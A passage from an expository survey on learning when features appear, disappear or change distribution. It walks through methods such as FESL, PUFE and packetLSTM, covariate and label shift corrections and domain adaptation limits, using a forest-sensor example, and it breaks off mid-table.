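A linear map cannot reproduce a curved relation between old and new features. *Online Deep Learning from Doubly-Streaming Data* (Lian, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) tested FESL on five language pairs after passing the new features through an S-shaped function, which made the relation more strongly non-linear. The paper measured regret, here the average gap between a learner's recent accuracy and that of the best classifier in hindsight. FESL had higher regret on all five pairs than a simple baseline that fills in zeros for missing features and in effect starts afresh. For English to French, FESL's regret was 0.345 and the baseline's was 0.326. The difference exceeded the variation between runs only for French to Spanish, where the regrets were 0.336 and 0.272. These results are consistent with FESL's bound, which compares FESL only with its own two models.

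Lian and colleagues' method, OLD³S, replaces the linear map with neural networks. One network learns to compress the old features into a short code, and it can train during the whole first phase instead of only during the overlap. Once the new features appear, a second network learns to compress them into a similar code, and a decoder reconstructs the old features from it. The method also adjusts the depth of its networks as data arrive, because shallow networks learn faster from a stream but deep ones can eventually represent more.

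OLD³S reduced the regret for English to French to 0.068. A variant that differed only in using a linear map had a regret of 0.168. Of the improvement over FESL, 0.177 therefore came with the change to deep networks and 0.100 with the non-linear map. On photographs of house numbers, the map accounted for an even smaller part, with regrets of 0.806 for FESL, 0.144 for the linear variant and 0.089 for OLD³S.

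Knowing how closely two feature spaces are related would help before choosing a map between them. *One-Pass Feature Evolvable Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xing, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this, the Kernel Ortho-Mapping discrepancy. It compares the spaces through kernel functions, which express how similar two instances are, and the paper links it to the best classifiers in each space. That link matters because a map can reconstruct most old readings well and still reconstruct poorly the few that the classifier relied on.

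A map can also become outdated. If the foresters replace their sensors in September, the overlap covers only September weather, and the relation between an old humidity sensor and a new one may differ in frost. FESL keeps M fixed after the overlap, so the old model would learn from increasingly distorted readings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Feature and Distribution Evolvable Streams*, address streams in which both the features and the distribution change, and note that guarantees for such streams are hard to give.

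FESL assumes that all the old features vanish at the same moment, because sensors of the same type have the same expected lifespan, but real battery lives vary. If one old sensor fails before the overlap, the old model lacks an input and FESL has not yet learned a map to estimate it. If the sensor fails halfway through the overlap, FESL can use only half of the shared instances to learn how to reconstruct its readings. If some old sensors outlast the overlap, FESL as designed keeps estimating readings that it could observe, whereas OPID would use them directly. Neither method is designed for sensors that drop out and return without a pattern.

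## Features that come and go without warning

If the old sensors fail one by one, the overlap data from which FESL learns its map has gaps. *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) introduces PUFE, a method that fills the gaps before fitting the map. The foresters still have to install all the new sensors at about the same time, but they don't need to know when each old one will fail.

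### Completing the overlap

PUFE can estimate a lost reading only if the old sensors were partly redundant. Suppose a few underlying causes, such as temperature and humidity, determine all the readings. Each instance is then a combination of a few basic patterns, and the number of patterns r is the rank of the data. PUFE extracts these patterns from the earlier stream in a single pass and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. When an instance m arrives with readings from only a set Ω of working sensors, PUFE finds the combination z that fits those readings best:

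z = arg min ‖m_Ω − V_Ω·z‖²

The product V·z then gives a complete set of readings. For example, suppose the readings of three sensors have always been in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3. The third sensor has failed, and the other two read 2 and 4.2. The multiple of the pattern that best fits the two working sensors is (1·2 + 2·4.2)/(1² + 2²) = 2.08, so the estimate for the third sensor is 3·2.08 = 6.24.

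Hou and colleagues prove that this recovers an instance exactly, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of working sensors s satisfies

s ≥ 7·μ·r·ln(r·b/δ)

Here b is the number of instances in the overlap, and μ, which is at least 1, is larger if a few sensors dominate the patterns. With two patterns, 40 instances and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires at least 104 working sensors, more than many installations have. In practice, far fewer can be enough. If the readings contain no noise, two sensors are enough for two patterns, provided the sensors respond differently to the patterns. PUFE discards instances with too few readings.

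After filling in the missing old readings, PUFE works much like FESL, using a linear map and a weighted combination of models. But its rule for the weights has no constant to set and works with any number of models. New models can also be added later, for example when a third generation of sensors arrives.

The experiments used eight datasets with an artificial second feature space, plus the radio-tag data from the FESL study. The radio data came with a complete overlap, so Hou and colleagues deleted readings from it. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the eight datasets and squared error (lower is better) for the radio data.

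| Dataset | New model only | PUFE, complete overlap | PUFE, gaps left | PUFE, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-a | 68.8 | 78.8 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| svmguide3 | 68.0 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| kr-vs-kp | 61.1 | 73.5 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Radio tags (error) | 2.18 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.58 |

Filling the gaps made almost no difference on the artificial datasets, where it never raised PUFE's accuracy by more than 0.07 points. On the radio data, it recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the gaps. Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of redundancy, and found that the kr-vs-kp data, which describe chess positions, had full rank. The aerials in the radio experiment all received signals from the same tag, so the tag's position probably determined much of each reading. Even with the gaps unfilled, PUFE beat a new model on all nine datasets.

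### Haphazard inputs

PUFE doesn't allow for an old sensor that starts working again, or for new sensors that start at different times. *Aux-Drop* (2023) introduced the term "haphazard inputs" for streams in which features can come and go in any of these ways and the total number of features is unknown. *Online Learning under Haphazard Input Conditions* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2024) reviews the simple fixes and their weaknesses.

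| Kind of feature | Example in the forest | Simple repair | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | a sensor skips some readings | estimate them | the estimates may be biased |
| Late | a planned sensor has not started yet | use prior knowledge | the estimates may be very noisy |
| Sudden | a sensor appears unannounced | feed in random noise until it starts | the model needs a place for a feature nobody expects |
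| Obsolete | a sensor stops for good, without notice | extrapolate its old readings | the estimates get worse over time |

The learner often can't tell whether a missing feature will return. In an example from the review, two features are absent in the third round, and nothing in that round shows that one will return in the fourth and the other never will. If the learner deletes what it knows about missing features, it will sometimes need that knowledge again, but if it keeps everything, it will accumulate weights for features that never return. Not knowing the total number of features causes a related problem for models with a fixed number of inputs. Reserving too many inputs adds noise, while reserving too few means the model has to ignore useful features.

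Real test data are scarce. Only five of the 20 datasets in the review have features that come and go naturally, and researchers create gaps in the others by deleting values. One of the five contains 25,000 film reviews and uses 7,500 words as features. An average film review contains less than 2 percent of these words, and the dataset treats the rest as missing, although they are known to be absent from the text. When a sensor fails, the value it would have measured is unknown, so good results on film reviews are weak evidence that a method can cope with broken equipment.

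### One memory unit per feature

A network with a fixed input layer has nowhere to put a sudden feature. Agarwal, Naidu and colleagues (2024), in *packetLSTM*, avoid this by giving each feature its own small network, which they add when the feature first appears. Each one is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a unit that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next in a short-term and a long-term memory. For each instance, packetLSTM proceeds as follows:

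1. It activates only the units whose features are present. A silent sensor's unit keeps its short-term memory unchanged.
2. Each active unit receives the new reading, the time since its last reading, its own short-term memory, and a long-term memory that all the units share.
3. Each active unit produces a new short-term memory and a proposal for the shared memory.
4. The method pools the short-term memories into one list of numbers and the proposals into another, taking the mean or maximum at each position.
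5. A final classifier uses both lists to make a prediction. Once the true label arrives, the method adjusts the network's weights.

The pooling step lets the classifier work with any number of features. Suppose three units return the memories (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5). Their mean is (0.4, 0.5) and their maximum is (0.6, 0.9). If the third sensor drops out, neither changes in this case, but the sum falls from (1.2, 1.5) to (0.8, 1.0), which the classifier could mistake for a change in the forest. On income data in which the share of available features alternated between 25 and 75 percent, mean pooling gave a balanced accuracy of 62.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for sum pooling.

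Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes, so with two classes, guessing scores 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues compared packetLSTM with ten earlier methods for haphazard inputs and with a single LSTM whose missing inputs they filled in using three techniques. The table shows the best result from each group.

| Dataset | Features present | Best earlier method | Single LSTM, gaps filled | packetLSTM |
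|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic04 (gamma rays) | 25% | 56.0 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| magic04 | 75% | 63.2 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| a8a (incomes) | 25% | 60.7 | 54.1 | 60.5 |
| a8a | 75% | 71.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| SUSY (particle physics) | 25% | 62.0 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| SUSY | 75% | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 25% | 51.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| HIGGS | 75% | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| imdb (film reviews) | under 2% | 82.2 | 50.4 | 85.1 |

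packetLSTM was the best or nearly the best everywhere, but the single LSTM did better than all the earlier specialised methods on magic04 and HIGGS. It has to know the full list of features in advance, which the definition of haphazard inputs rules out. A forest owner who keeps an inventory of sensors may well have such a list, though, and with 75 percent of the features present, filling the gaps then costs little. On the film reviews it failed completely. The strongest earlier method there was an ensemble of naive Bayes classifiers from 2006, which treat each word as a separate piece of evidence and can simply skip the absent ones.

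Another experiment tested whether packetLSTM retains what it learned from features that disappear for a long time. Half of the HIGGS features were present in the first, third and fifth parts of the stream, and the other half in the second and fourth. When a set of features returned, packetLSTM was between 0.9 and 1.9 points more accurate than a copy that started from scratch in each part. Most of the other methods got worse each time the same features returned.

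This memory takes up space because the method never identifies features as obsolete. It keeps a unit for every feature it has received, up to 7,500 for the film reviews.

### Simpler designs

Several neural methods for haphazard inputs, including Aux-Drop, rely on hedging, which attaches a classifier to each layer of the network and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Each classifier has a weight α_i, much as FESL weighs its two models. In *Hedging Is Not All You Need*, Buckchash, Biswas and colleagues (2024) question whether hedging is necessary. They point out that this average resembles the weighted sum in a network with weighted residual connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers. The resemblance is incomplete because hedging also trains each classifier on its own loss, but it led them to replace hedging with self-attention, in which the network learns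 how much each input should influence the others. Their model, HapNet, trains on copies of each instance with some unreliable features hidden at random, and assumes that other features are always available.

HapNet did best on records of Italian electricity demand. With half of the unreliable features present, its loss was 0.451, compared with 0.603 for Aux-Drop. With 99 percent present, the losses were 0.225 and 0.479. HapNet's lead was larger when almost nothing was missing, so it seems to be a better model for these data in general, and its advantage is little evidence that it handles missing features better.

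The results on four other datasets were mixed. On the income data, HapNet made about 6,510 errors and Aux-Drop made 6,710. On magic04, HapNet made 6,390 and the better version of Aux-Drop made 5,380. On the vehicle dataset svmguide3, HapNet made 300 errors and Aux-Drop made 297. A program that always chose the more common class would make 296 errors on svmguide3, based on the class proportions in Agarwal and colleagues' review.

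Buckchash and colleagues also tried a harder problem, in which the data no longer show which sensor each reading came from. They extended HapNet with a recurrent memory and considered the results promising. However, on the electricity data with 80 percent of the features present, the loss rose from 0.320 to 0.709. That is slightly worse than the loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from always giving both classes a probability of one half.

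Another way to avoid specialised networks is to draw each instance as a fixed-size image and pass it to an ordinary vision model, such as ResNet or a vision transformer. The image can show whichever features are present, so the model's structure doesn't need to change. Unlike packetLSTM, which adds a unit for a new feature, this approach has to fit the feature into the same image. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for such models, has fewer than seven pixels for each of 7,500 features, so the approach seems better suited to dozens of sensors than to thousands of words.

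### Repairing an ordinary table

Most models for ordinary tables can't add or deactivate components when the columns change. When a column disappears, the usual fix is imputation, which fills each empty cell with a substitute value, often the column's mean in the training data. Practitioners usually delete new columns, which is called truncation. Both methods keep the model running, but truncation discards information, and mean imputation treats every row as average on the missing feature.

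How much a sensor failure changes the disease score 2a − 0.5b depends on which sensor fails. Suppose the readings of sensors A and B both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A tree with readings a = 8 and b = 4 has a score of 16 − 2 = 14. If B fails and the program substitutes 5, the score becomes 13.5. If A fails instead, the score becomes 10 − 2 = 8, and the program may classify a sick tree as healthy.

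For a feature with weight w, mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing every reading with a constant c changes the score by an average squared amount of

w²·(σ² + (μ − c)²)

With the mean as the constant, the second term is zero. The average squared change is 4·4 = 16 for A and 0.25·4 = 1 for B. Losing A has 16 times the effect because its weight is four times B's. If several sensors fail and their readings are independent, their average squared changes add up. If a surviving sensor tracks A closely, it could supply most of the lost information, but mean imputation doesn't use it.

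A poorly chosen constant can do more harm than a random draw from A's past readings. Substituting zero gives an average squared change of 4·(4 + 25) = 116, compared with 32 for the random draw. Zero is a good choice only if the readings have been rescaled to have a mean of zero.

This may help explain why *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that four default ways of handling a lost column were not much better than inserting random numbers. The four were inserting the column's minimum, inserting zero, treating "missing" as a separate category, and always following the left branch of a decision tree. Mean imputation also has limits. *Data Language Models* (2026), which promotes a competing model, tested mean imputation with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on 15 datasets. When 70 percent of the test values were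 missing at random, the average AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.642.

### Measuring the damage

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of lost features on twelve datasets. It compared tree-based models, neural networks, general language models and language models adapted to tables. Its four scenarios removed a single feature, the most relevant features first, the least relevant first, or a random selection. For models that need a fixed number of inputs, it replaced each removed feature with that feature's mean. Language models read each row as text, so they can work without the missing entry.

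Most of the models handled missing features poorly, and the drop in performance depended heavily on which features were removed. The drop was roughly linear in the summed importance of the removed features, with a correlation of 0.74, which accounts for about 55 percent of the variation. For a linear model with independent features, as in the example of A and B, the relation would be exactly linear if importance were defined as w²σ². Real features overlap and interact, which probably explains much of the remaining variation.

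A model can lose even prominent features with little harm when other features carry the same information. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested tabular foundation models on profiles of the bacteria in patients' samples. These models learn from many other tables in advance, then predict from the labelled rows of a new one. Removing the most abundant but uninformative bacteria generally had a mild effect, and robustness depended more on where the useful signal lay in each dataset than on the model's design. Imputation could itself cause problems for TabDPT, a model that had learned from tables with many genuine zeros. When a program replaced the zeros in a new profile with realistic positive values, the profile no longer resembled the labelled ones that TabDPT used for comparison.

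Cheng and colleagues also found that models with better results in a closed environment tended to do better after losing features. This helps in choosing a model, but better models don't necessarily lose less accuracy. A model that falls from 90 to 80 percent accuracy still beats one that falls from 80 to 75, although it has lost twice as much. Both the final accuracy and the size of the drop therefore matter to an owner who expects many sensors to fail.

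The follow-up study tested two remedies based on language models. The first, LLM-IMPUTE, describes the task and the lost feature to a language model, which suggests a realistic range and then picks a value from it. This improved performance by about 5 percent on average across nine datasets, although two of the eleven models became less accurate on the electricity data. The method makes one request per dataset, so each lost feature gets the same value in every row. It can supply a sensible constant when the training data are gone, but it can't restore the differences between one tree and another. It also depends on meaningful column names.

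The second remedy, ATLLM, works without such names. It trains a language model on the original rows and on copies with some features missing. When many features disappeared, it outperformed every other model in the comparison, including TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model that did very well when few did. Overall, it improved classification accuracy by 3 percent and reduced regression error by 5 percent relative to existing approaches.

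Both studies tested only the loss of features, so they did not measure how much truncation hurts performance. The harm could be large in a forest where a new sensor C replaces sensor A and measures exactly the same thing. A program with the two default repairs would delete C's readings and use A's old average instead.

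## How a change of distribution misleads a trained model

A model can make many more mistakes when features and classes occur in different proportions than in training, or are related differently, even if the features and classes themselves stay the same. For example, a forest may change while every sensor in it keeps working.

### Three kinds of change

There are two ways to split the joint distribution of instances and labels into factors:

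P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) describes how often each instance occurs, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each label for that instance. P(y) is the share of instances in each class, and P(x|y) describes how often each instance occurs within a class.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | more readings come from winter, but each reading, with its date, means what it did before |
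| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | a disease spreads, but infected trees give the same readings as before |
| Concept drift | P(y\|x) | possibly nothing | the foresters start to count mild damage as disease |

These definitions overlap. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, because the same reading becomes a stronger sign of a disease as the disease spreads. "Concept drift" here therefore means a change in P(y|x) that new class proportions alone do not explain. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that label shift can also overlap with covariate shift. For example, if every reading belongs to only one class, P(y|x) is always 0 or 1, and a change in the class proportions does not change it. The paper avoids the ambiguity by requiring P(x|y) to change in covariate shift.

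The causal direction between features and label offers some guidance on which kind of shift to expect. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reviews a convention that ties covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, such as recognising a movement from body sensors, and label shift to problems where the label determines the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. A forest monitor mostly fits the label-shift case. But winter also changes the readings of healthy trees, so an outbreak in December would fit neither type of shift exactly.

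### What the readings alone can show

Suppose a sensor for diseased trees reports only "high" or "low". In the training data, 5 percent of trees were diseased, and the sensor read high for 80 percent of diseased trees and 10 percent of healthy ones. High readings therefore made up 0.05·0.80 + 0.95·0.10 = 13.5 percent of all readings, and a tree with a high reading had a 0.04/0.135 ≈ 30 percent chance of being diseased. Later, 24 percent of readings are high, which has at least three possible explanations.

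| Explanation | Trees now diseased | Chance of disease after a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the disease has spread | 20% | 67% |
| Covariate shift: high readings are more common but mean the same | 8% | 30% |
| Concept drift: because of heat, about 21 percent of healthy trees now give high readings, up from 10 | 5% | 17% |

Tasche (2023) states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that, without labels from the new setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Unlabelled readings can sometimes rule out label shift, though. No mixture of the old healthy and diseased trees gives high readings more than 80 percent of the time, so label shift alone could not explain a share of 90 percent. Covariate shift is compatible with any change in the readings. The quickest way to decide is to inspect some trees. Among 50 trees with high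 readings, the three explanations predict about 33, 15 and 8 diseased ones.

A more general assumption doesn't remove the need for this. Factorizable joint shift, which Tasche examines, requires only that

P_use(x, y) / P_train(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

for some functions u and v. It includes covariate shift (v = 1) and label shift (u = 1), but unlabelled data do not determine u and v. Tasche finds sparse joint shift more useful for estimating class proportions. It lets the class proportions change together with a few features, while the distribution of the other features, given the class and those few, stays fixed.

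### A definition that changes the answer

Zhou defines prior probability shift, also called label shift, as a change in P(y) that leaves P(y|x) the same. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in *OEBench*, a benchmark based on Zhou's categories. They say they follow Souza and colleagues, but Souza and colleagues hold P(x|y) fixed and warn that P(y|x) may change.

The difference matters because the overall share of diseased trees is the average of P(y|x) over all readings. If P(y|x) stays the same, that share can change only when P(x) does, so Zhou's version of prior probability shift is a special case of covariate shift. A programmer who followed Zhou's version during the outbreak would leave the prediction at 30 percent, although the correct figure is 67 percent. If the foresters inspect trees whose chance of disease is above one half, they would miss this tree.

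### Weighting the training examples

Suppose 80 percent of the training data come from summer and 20 percent from winter, but the monitor's readings in use are 30 percent summer and 70 percent winter. The model is wrong on 5 percent of summer readings and 25 percent of winter ones. Its error is 0.8·5 + 0.2·25 = 9 percent on the training distribution and 0.3·5 + 0.7·25 = 19 percent in use. The overall error rises because more of the readings come from winter, even though the error rate within each season is unchanged.

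Under covariate shift, the labelled training data can reveal the higher error. The risk in use is

R_use(f) = Σ P_use(x) · P(y|x) · ℓ(x, y, f(x))

where the sum runs over all instances and labels. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_train(x) gives

R_use(f) = Σ P_train(x) · P(y|x) · [P_use(x)/P_train(x)] · ℓ(x, y, f(x)) = E_train[w(x) · ℓ(x, y, f(x))]

with w(x) = P_use(x)/P_train(x). This is importance weighting, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The derivation needs P(y|x) to be the same in training and use. In the example, each summer instance gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each winter instance a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted training error is 0.8·0.375·5 + 0.2·3.5·25 = 19 percent, as it should be.

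The price is a less precise estimate, because a few examples now count for a lot. A common approximation of how many equally weighted examples the data are worth is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For 800 summer and 200 winter examples, the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,562.5 ≈ 390. If only 20 of the 1,000 examples came from winter, each winter example would have a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would fall to about 41. With no winter examples, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps are typical of many modern problems with large numbers of features.

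Here the weights come from the dates of the readings. In other tasks, the learner has to estimate w(x) from unlabelled instances. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights so that the weighted training instances, as a whole, resemble the new ones.

### When weighting improves the model

Weighting always changes the estimate of the risk, but it doesn't always lead to a better model. Suppose training has to choose between the model above and another that is wrong on 12 percent of summer readings and 10 percent of winter ones. On the unweighted training data, the first model has an error of 9 percent and the second 11.6 percent, so training chooses the first. With the weights, the errors become 19 percent and 10.6 percent, so training chooses the second, which is the better model for the new mix of seasons.

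That choice arises only because neither model is good in both seasons. If the family of models contains the true P(y|x), the same model is best for any mix. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues for this case. When a learner fits such a family by maximum likelihood without any weights, its excess risk in use is, under certain conditions, at most proportional to

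Tr(I_use · I_train⁻¹) / n

I_use and I_train are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information instances from each distribution provide about the model's parameters. If the distributions are equal, the trace Tr equals the number of parameters. It grows if predictions in use depend on parameters that the training data provide little information about. Flexible models therefore need weights less, though a model that is flexible enough in theory may still lack the winter examples to learn from.

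### Correcting for new class proportions

Label shift has a simpler correction, which works on the model's outputs and requires no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. For each class k,

P_train(x|k) = P_train(k|x) · P_train(x) / P_train(k)

and the same equation holds in use. Since P(x|k) has not changed, the two right-hand sides are equal. Solving for P_use(k|x) gives

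P_use(k|x) = P_train(k|x) · [P_use(k)/P_train(k)] · [P_train(x)/P_use(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can correct the predictions by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new class share to the old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a tree a 0.30 chance of disease, and the share of diseased trees has risen from 5 to 20 percent. The diseased class gets 0.30·(0.20/0.05) = 1.2 and the healthy class gets 0.70·(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.589. The corrected probability of disease is 1.2/1.789 ≈ 0.67.

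Saerens and colleagues were thinking of medical studies, where researchers often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A forest team might likewise train a model on equal numbers of diseased and healthy trees, to get enough diseased examples. If only 5 percent of the trees it is later used on are diseased, a predicted disease probability of 0.90 should be corrected to 0.32. Without the correction, the team would inspect many healthy trees.

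### Estimating the proportions without labels

The correction requires the new class shares, which nobody knows at first. A confusion matrix makes it possible to estimate them. It records how often the classifier assigns each label to instances of each class, and under label shift these rates stay the same. If π is the new share of diseased trees and the classifier calls every high reading diseased, then

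share flagged = 0.80·π + 0.10·(1 − π)

With 24 percent flagged, π = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. With more classes, the learner solves a system of such equations, one per class.

Lipton and colleagues stress that the classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, this means the classifier must flag diseased and healthy trees at different rates. Every class that appears in use must also have training examples, so the method cannot handle a new disease.

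A weak classifier needs far more data. With 1,000 unlabelled readings, chance gives the flagged share a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70, the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags diseased and healthy trees, gives an error of 1.9 points in the prevalence. If the classifier instead flagged 30 percent of diseased trees and 20 percent of healthy ones, the difference would be 0.10 and the error about 13 points. Lipton and colleagues' general bound has the same structure, with the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in place of this difference.

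Saerens and colleagues' own method uses the predicted probabilities instead of the final labels. It corrects every prediction using the current guess for the class shares, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the next guess, and repeats. In the sensor example, the guesses for the share of diseased trees start at 5, 8.0, 11.3 and 14.2 percent and eventually reach 20. The first new guess, 8 percent, is the average of the uncorrected predictions. It would be correct under covariate shift, so stopping after one round amounts to assuming covariate shift.

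The experiment tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. A small neural network was trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, then classified test sets in which the share of the first class ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| True share of first class | Repeated-averaging estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by repeated averaging | Accuracy, corrected with true share |
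|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction recovered most of the available accuracy even though the estimated class shares were several points off. A statistical test for changed proportions was significant in all ten runs whenever the share had changed, and in none when it had not. The confusion-matrix estimates were probably worse because Saerens and colleagues counted errors on the training examples, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time would put about 18 percent of instances in a class that accounts for 10 percent, so the confusion-matrix method had corrected almost nothing.

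### Why concept drift requires labels

If the foresters start to count mild damage as disease, some of the correct answers change but the readings don't. A program that receives only the readings can't detect this change, even by inspecting their distribution, so it will give the same answers as before.

Often the readings change too, but that may not be enough to correct the model unless someone knows how they changed. Souza and colleagues give the example of a change that adds a constant to every feature value. Suppose healthy trees used to average 10 and diseased ones 12. If all the sensors start to read 2 units too high, healthy trees look diseased. An engineer who knows about the fault can subtract 2, but the unlabelled readings do not contain that knowledge. Souza and colleagues also dispute an earlier claim that changes affecting both the inputs and their relation to the labels are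 rare, since a simple offset like this one can cause them. If new labels keep arriving, a model can use them to follow such changes over time.

### When no method can adapt

Covariate shift sounds like a strong assumption, since it keeps the correct answer for every instance fixed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it guarantees surprisingly little. Their learner has labelled training instances and unlabelled instances from the new setting. An earlier result bounds how far the error of any rule h in a given family can differ between the two:

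|R_use(h) − R_train(h)| ≤ λ + d

Here λ is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the family can achieve. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to a region where two rules in the family disagree. If both λ and d are small, ordinary training works. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither condition can be dropped, even when covariate shift holds.

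Suppose training readings fall only on odd multiples of a tiny number and all come from healthy trees, while readings in use fall only on even multiples. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both, so d is close to zero for rules based on a threshold. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs in both settings and so the labels cannot conflict. But the trees behind the even readings could be all healthy or all diseased, and the learner's data would be the same. Whatever rule the learner chooses, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much data of the same kind it has.

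Weighting can make things worse. Suppose training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and trees are healthy below 0.7, diseased from 0.7 to 0.9, and healthy again above 0.9. The learner can only choose a threshold, calling trees below it healthy and trees above it diseased. Ordinary training picks 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of readings. In use, all readings lie between 0.9 and 1. If those trees are still healthy, the unweighted rule is wrong about every one, while weighting moves the threshold to 1 and makes no errors. If those trees have become diseased, the unweighted rule is always right and the weighted one always wrong. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but Ben-David and colleagues adapt the example with the odd and even readings so that the assumption holds and the learner still can't tell the two cases apart.

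Forests are unlikely to switch between healthy and diseased with every tiny change in a sensor reading. If P(y|x) changes slowly with x, nearby training examples are informative and the construction fails. But with thousands of features, a new instance may have no close neighbours in the training data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total data required can grow without limit as the number of possible instances grows. They also describe settings where most of that data can be unlabelled, which makes the result less discouraging for a forest with many sensors.

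### How robust current models are

The choice of method depends largely on what data are available from the new setting. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe transfer learning as using labelled data from that setting, domain adaptation as using unlabelled data, and domain generalisation as using none. They also note that researchers have not agreed on best practices for detecting shifts in real-world data with many features. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), which surveys models for data with a network structure, reports losses from shifting distributions in nearly every area of application. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in images, warns that progress on benchmarks can overstate robustness, because a detector that scores well on one popular shift, such as from clear weather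 to fog, may not handle others.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three base language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on real users' prompts from one period, user group or region, then tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on data from the new setting. The models lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the change was between user groups. The 73 percent measures how often the other model's answer was judged better, not how much better it was, although the abstract describes it as a performance drop. The result is strong evidence that suitable training data help small specialised models, but weaker evidence about whether the answers became unusable.

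On tabular data, a change of distribution can lower the average score only slightly. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN-3.5, a recent tabular foundation model, on data from three US states. Its average score was 79.8 when the labelled examples came from the same state as the test data and 78.3 when they came from another. The score for the worst-performing group of people fell from 67.1 to 64.3. The gap between that group and the average was much larger than the drop from changing states. A population with more members of the group would therefore lower the average further, as more winter readings did in the forest. The paper's method, applied to another version of TabPFN, raised the worst group's score across states from 64.2 to 68.3 while the average stayed almost the same.

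Some shifts do no measurable harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined 14 datasets with changes such as a different hospital, a different sex, or the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. It classified each shift as benign or harmful by checking whether accuracy had dropped by more than chance could explain. An alarm that responds to every change in the inputs would go off for both kinds. The forest team would then use its inspections on winters that the model handles well, and still get no warning when the readings stay the same but their meaning changes.

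## Following a distribution that keeps changing

The corrections for label shift and covariate shift compare one training distribution with one later distribution. But a forest monitor runs for years, and its readings may follow a slightly different distribution every week. The distribution may change again before the team has collected enough readings to estimate it.

No method can keep up with a distribution that changes arbitrarily at every moment. Zhou therefore assumes that recent data resemble present data, and that older data resemble them less. The learner can then use last week's readings in place of the present ones it lacks. This assumption is reasonable for a disease that spreads slowly, but less so for seasonal data, since this January may resemble last January more than the November just before it.

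### How much of the past to use

A sliding window keeps the most recent n instances and discards the rest. Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around a mean with a noise variance of 1, and the mean rises by 0.01 per step. The average of the last n readings estimates the current mean. Noise contributes 1/n to its expected squared error. The readings are also (n − 1)/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the mean by 0.01 times that number:

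error = 1/n + (0.01·(n − 1)/2)²

| Window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
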